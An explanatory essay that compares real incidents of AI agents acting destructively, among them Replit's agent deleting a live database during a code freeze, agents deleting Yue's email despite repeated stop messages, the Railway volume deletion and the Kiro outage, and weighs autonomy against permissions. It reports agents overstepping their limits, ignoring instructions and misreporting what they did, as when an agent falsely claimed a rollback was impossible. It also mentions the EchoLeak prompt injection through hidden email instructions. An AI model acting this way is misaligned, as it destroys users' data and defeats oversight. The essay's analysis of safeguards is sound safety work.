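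The deletion took nine seconds, with no request for confirmation. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, reports that Crane was watching from his computer, but his watching did not prevent it. He realised something was wrong when he started getting texts about systems going down.

The nominal level of autonomy is less clear, because Crane doesn't say in his post which of Cursor's approval settings was on. The project's written rules prohibited destructive actions that nobody had requested, but Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

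Thirty hours after the deletion, Crane believed that PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab later reported in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had recovered all the data, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Rental firms still had customers at the counter that Saturday and no record of who they were, but anyone who read only the first account would overestimate the severity.

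The single change that would probably have helped most is a delay on deletions made through Railway's API, which the agent used. Railway's website already held deletions for 48 hours, during which a customer could reverse them, but deletions through the API took effect at once. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so with the same delay in the API he could probably have undone the deletion that afternoon. Railway has since added the delay.

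A narrower token is the more obvious remedy. Crane complains that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, though he concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious. But the workspace and project tokens he describes limit which parts of an account a program can reach, and he doesn't say they limit what it can do there. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token for that project might still have been able to delete its database. A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion.

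An approval prompt might have worked too. The command contained the word "volumeDelete", and players in Wauters's game missed only 11.7% of openly destructive commands. But the command identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, which doesn't show whether the data is live. If Crane had also assumed that the volume belonged to the test environment, he might well have approved the command.

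### Instructions that nothing enforced

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, an agent from the coding service Replit had deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told it not to change any code without permission. He had also declared a code freeze, and SFist (2025) quotes a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". NDTV reports that he complained the deletion came without warning.

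By those instructions, Lemkin was in the loop. But the agent could act without him, so by the do-nothing test he was out of it. Nobody chose that level of autonomy. Lemkin had asked for a lower one and couldn't have known he hadn't got it until the agent had deleted the database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several fixes (Fortune, 2025). Separating development databases from live ones reduces the agent's permissions, better rollback makes more harm reversible, and a planning-only mode enforces roughly what Lemkin had asked for in words. Separation would have protected his data most reliably, because it works even if the agent ignores every instruction. It wouldn't have stopped the agent from breaking the freeze and changing the development copy.

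Both agents wrote apologetic explanations afterwards, and these are poor evidence. The Replit agent said it had "panicked" and told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he then recovered the data himself. Crane presents his agent's "confession" as proof of which rules it broke, but the model wrote it after the event in answer to a question. Ezell and colleagues warn that even the reasoning a model writes while working may not match how it reached its decision. Investigators can still use these explanations as a list of things to check. For example, the log should show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before deleting the volume.

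An instruction also failed in a case unrelated to writing software. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation to save space, and the instruction was lost.

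Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and a screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she repeated this in capitals. The agent kept deleting. She ran to the computer hosting it and, as Tom's Hardware reports, killed the processes by hand.

Yue had far more time than Crane. She noticed the problem, understood it and decided to act within about a minute, but couldn't stop the agent from her phone. A working stop command would have saved some of her email. Read-only access would have saved all of it, since the agent didn't need the power to delete to make suggestions. But it would have needed that power once she had agreed to them, so an approval step in the software, which condensing couldn't erase, would have suited the whole job better.

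### Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage

People disagree about whether autonomy was involved in a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Part of AWS failed for 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The Financial Times, citing anonymous sources inside the company, attributed the failure to Amazon's coding agent Kiro. TechTarget repeats one source's claim that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

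Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Gizmodo quotes the company as calling the problem "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon says the failure affected one service, which customers use to track their costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the failure. It also says the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage is false.

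That distinction is hard to maintain. According to Gizmodo, a change like this normally needed two people's approval, but the agent had the engineer's permissions and made the change without that approval. If so, the wrong permissions removed the people from the loop. One of Amazon's remedies was mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which puts a second person back in the loop.

Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment. But judging whether an engineer would have done so requires figures on how often people and agents make such a choice with the same access, and nobody has published any. Neither side's account is disinterested, since Amazon has an interest in protecting its product, Kiro, and some of its engineers reportedly resent being steered towards it.

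A later dispute at Amazon concerned outages in its online store. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before staff met to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that an engineer in that case followed bad advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If that is accurate, a person took the harmful action, so making agents wait for approval would not have prevented the outage, though correcting the wiki might have.

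### Too much autonomy or wrong permissions?

The table sets out the four cases in which an agent acted.

| | PocketOS | Replit | Kiro | Yue's inbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal oversight | Written rules; approval setting unclear | In the loop, by written instruction | Reportedly two people's approval | In the loop, by written instruction |
| Effective oversight | A watcher who couldn't act in time | None | None before the change | None until she reached the computer |
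| Permissions | A token with access to the whole account | Could change the live database | The engineer's, through a misconfigured role | Could delete email |
| What someone could undo | All the data, after days of disruption | The data, by hand | The service came back after a reported 13 hours | Possibly some, since the agent was moving emails to the trash |
| Time to intervene | Nine seconds | No warning | Amazon doesn't say | At least three minutes, but remote stop messages failed |
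| Most reliable single change | A 48-hour delay on deletions | Separate development and live databases | An approval step that the role couldn't bypass | An approval step outside the conversation |

One way to choose between the verdicts is to ask whether the task required the power the agent used to do the damage. If it didn't, the deployer can take the power away and lose nothing. If it did, taking it away would also stop the useful work, so the deployer has to choose between requiring approval, setting a smaller limit and adding a way to undo mistakes.

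At PocketOS, a routine job in a test environment didn't require the power to delete live data, so "wrong permissions" is the better explanation. Autonomy did contribute, because the agent chose to delete the data and searched for a way to carry it out. But a person approving its commands might have missed the problem, and the delay would have worked without human approval.

Both permissions and autonomy appear to have contributed to the Replit incident. The agent had no need to write to a live database during a code freeze, which suggests its permissions were too broad. It also acted with more autonomy than its user had allowed, and a planning-only mode would have addressed that directly. Lemkin would have been wrong to conclude that he should have given stricter instructions, since his were already strict.

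"Too much autonomy" better describes what happened to Yue's inbox. She intended to let the agent delete email eventually, so it would have needed that permission anyway. The agent didn't wait for her approval, and then the means of stopping it failed.

In the Kiro incident, the two verdicts describe the same fault. Kiro's job presumably included changing AWS systems, and the reported safeguard was a second person's approval, which depended on a role that someone had set up incorrectly. This overlap is probably common, because an approval step works only if the agent lacks permission to act without it.

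### Checks that worked

The same questions apply when an action is stopped before it does harm. Anthropic describes three actions that its automated reviewer stopped inside the company. One was the attempt to publish an internal report on a public site. In another, during a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to take on a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

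No person was in the loop for these actions, so they count against the view that removing people always leads to harm. They also suggest that the agents had wide permissions, since an agent whose command to stop 2,000 pods gets as far as the reviewer may well have the access to carry it out. The reviewer misses some dangerous commands, and Anthropic doesn't mention whether any other safeguard would have stopped this one. A company that has a near miss like the billing request should remove the agent's ability to assign administrative roles, even though the reviewer caught it.

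A person can also be the check that works. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one of its cyber evaluations, in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs and a human reviewer refused the most serious one.

### What incident reports leave out

Of these accounts, only the UK institute's gives the number of runs in which nothing happened. Without that number, incidents can't show which level of autonomy is riskier. Suppose a database lists 15 serious incidents with closely supervised agents and 15 with unsupervised ones. If the supervised agents did ten times as many tasks, the unsupervised agents had ten times as many serious incidents per task. If the supervised agents did a tenth as many tasks, they had the higher rate, by the same factor.

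The 177 cases that Bahidika took from the AI Incident Database show how tempting the mistake is. Counting the cases at each level gives this:

| Autonomy of the system | Cases | Cases with tangible harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 15 | 15% |
| Medium | 27 | 11 | 41% |
| High | 52 | 15 | 29% |

These are shares of reported incidents, not of all uses, so they don't show that a middle level is the most dangerous. People may also report a harmless failure more readily for some kinds of system than for others. The autonomy levels are uncertain too, because trained raters reading the same case often placed it differently. Agreement on autonomy between pairs of raters ranged from a kappa of 0.44 to 0.78.

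Near misses involving AI mostly go unrecorded. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry have formal systems for collecting them, while AI incident databases depend on news stories and voluntary reports. Anthropic chose its three examples and gives no total. It reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto since mid-May included a refusal by the automated reviewer, but some of those refusals will have been mistakes, so this isn't a count of harms avoided.

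Public reports also tend to omit the details that would identify the cause. Ezell and colleagues examine EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data without the user doing anything. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell from the public record whether the model misclassified the hidden text as the user's request or identified it as outside content and followed it anyway. Investigators would need the logs to tell which failure occurred, and the two may need different fixes.

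The people in well-known cases were also unusually likely to attract attention. Crane and Lemkin are founders who posted publicly about their losses, and Yue's job drew reporters to her story. A clerk's approval of a false $400 refund will probably never appear in an incident database, so public cases may exaggerate the share of failures in which no person approved the action. The shop can correct for this in its own records by counting every wrong refund, whoever approved it, including those caught in time.
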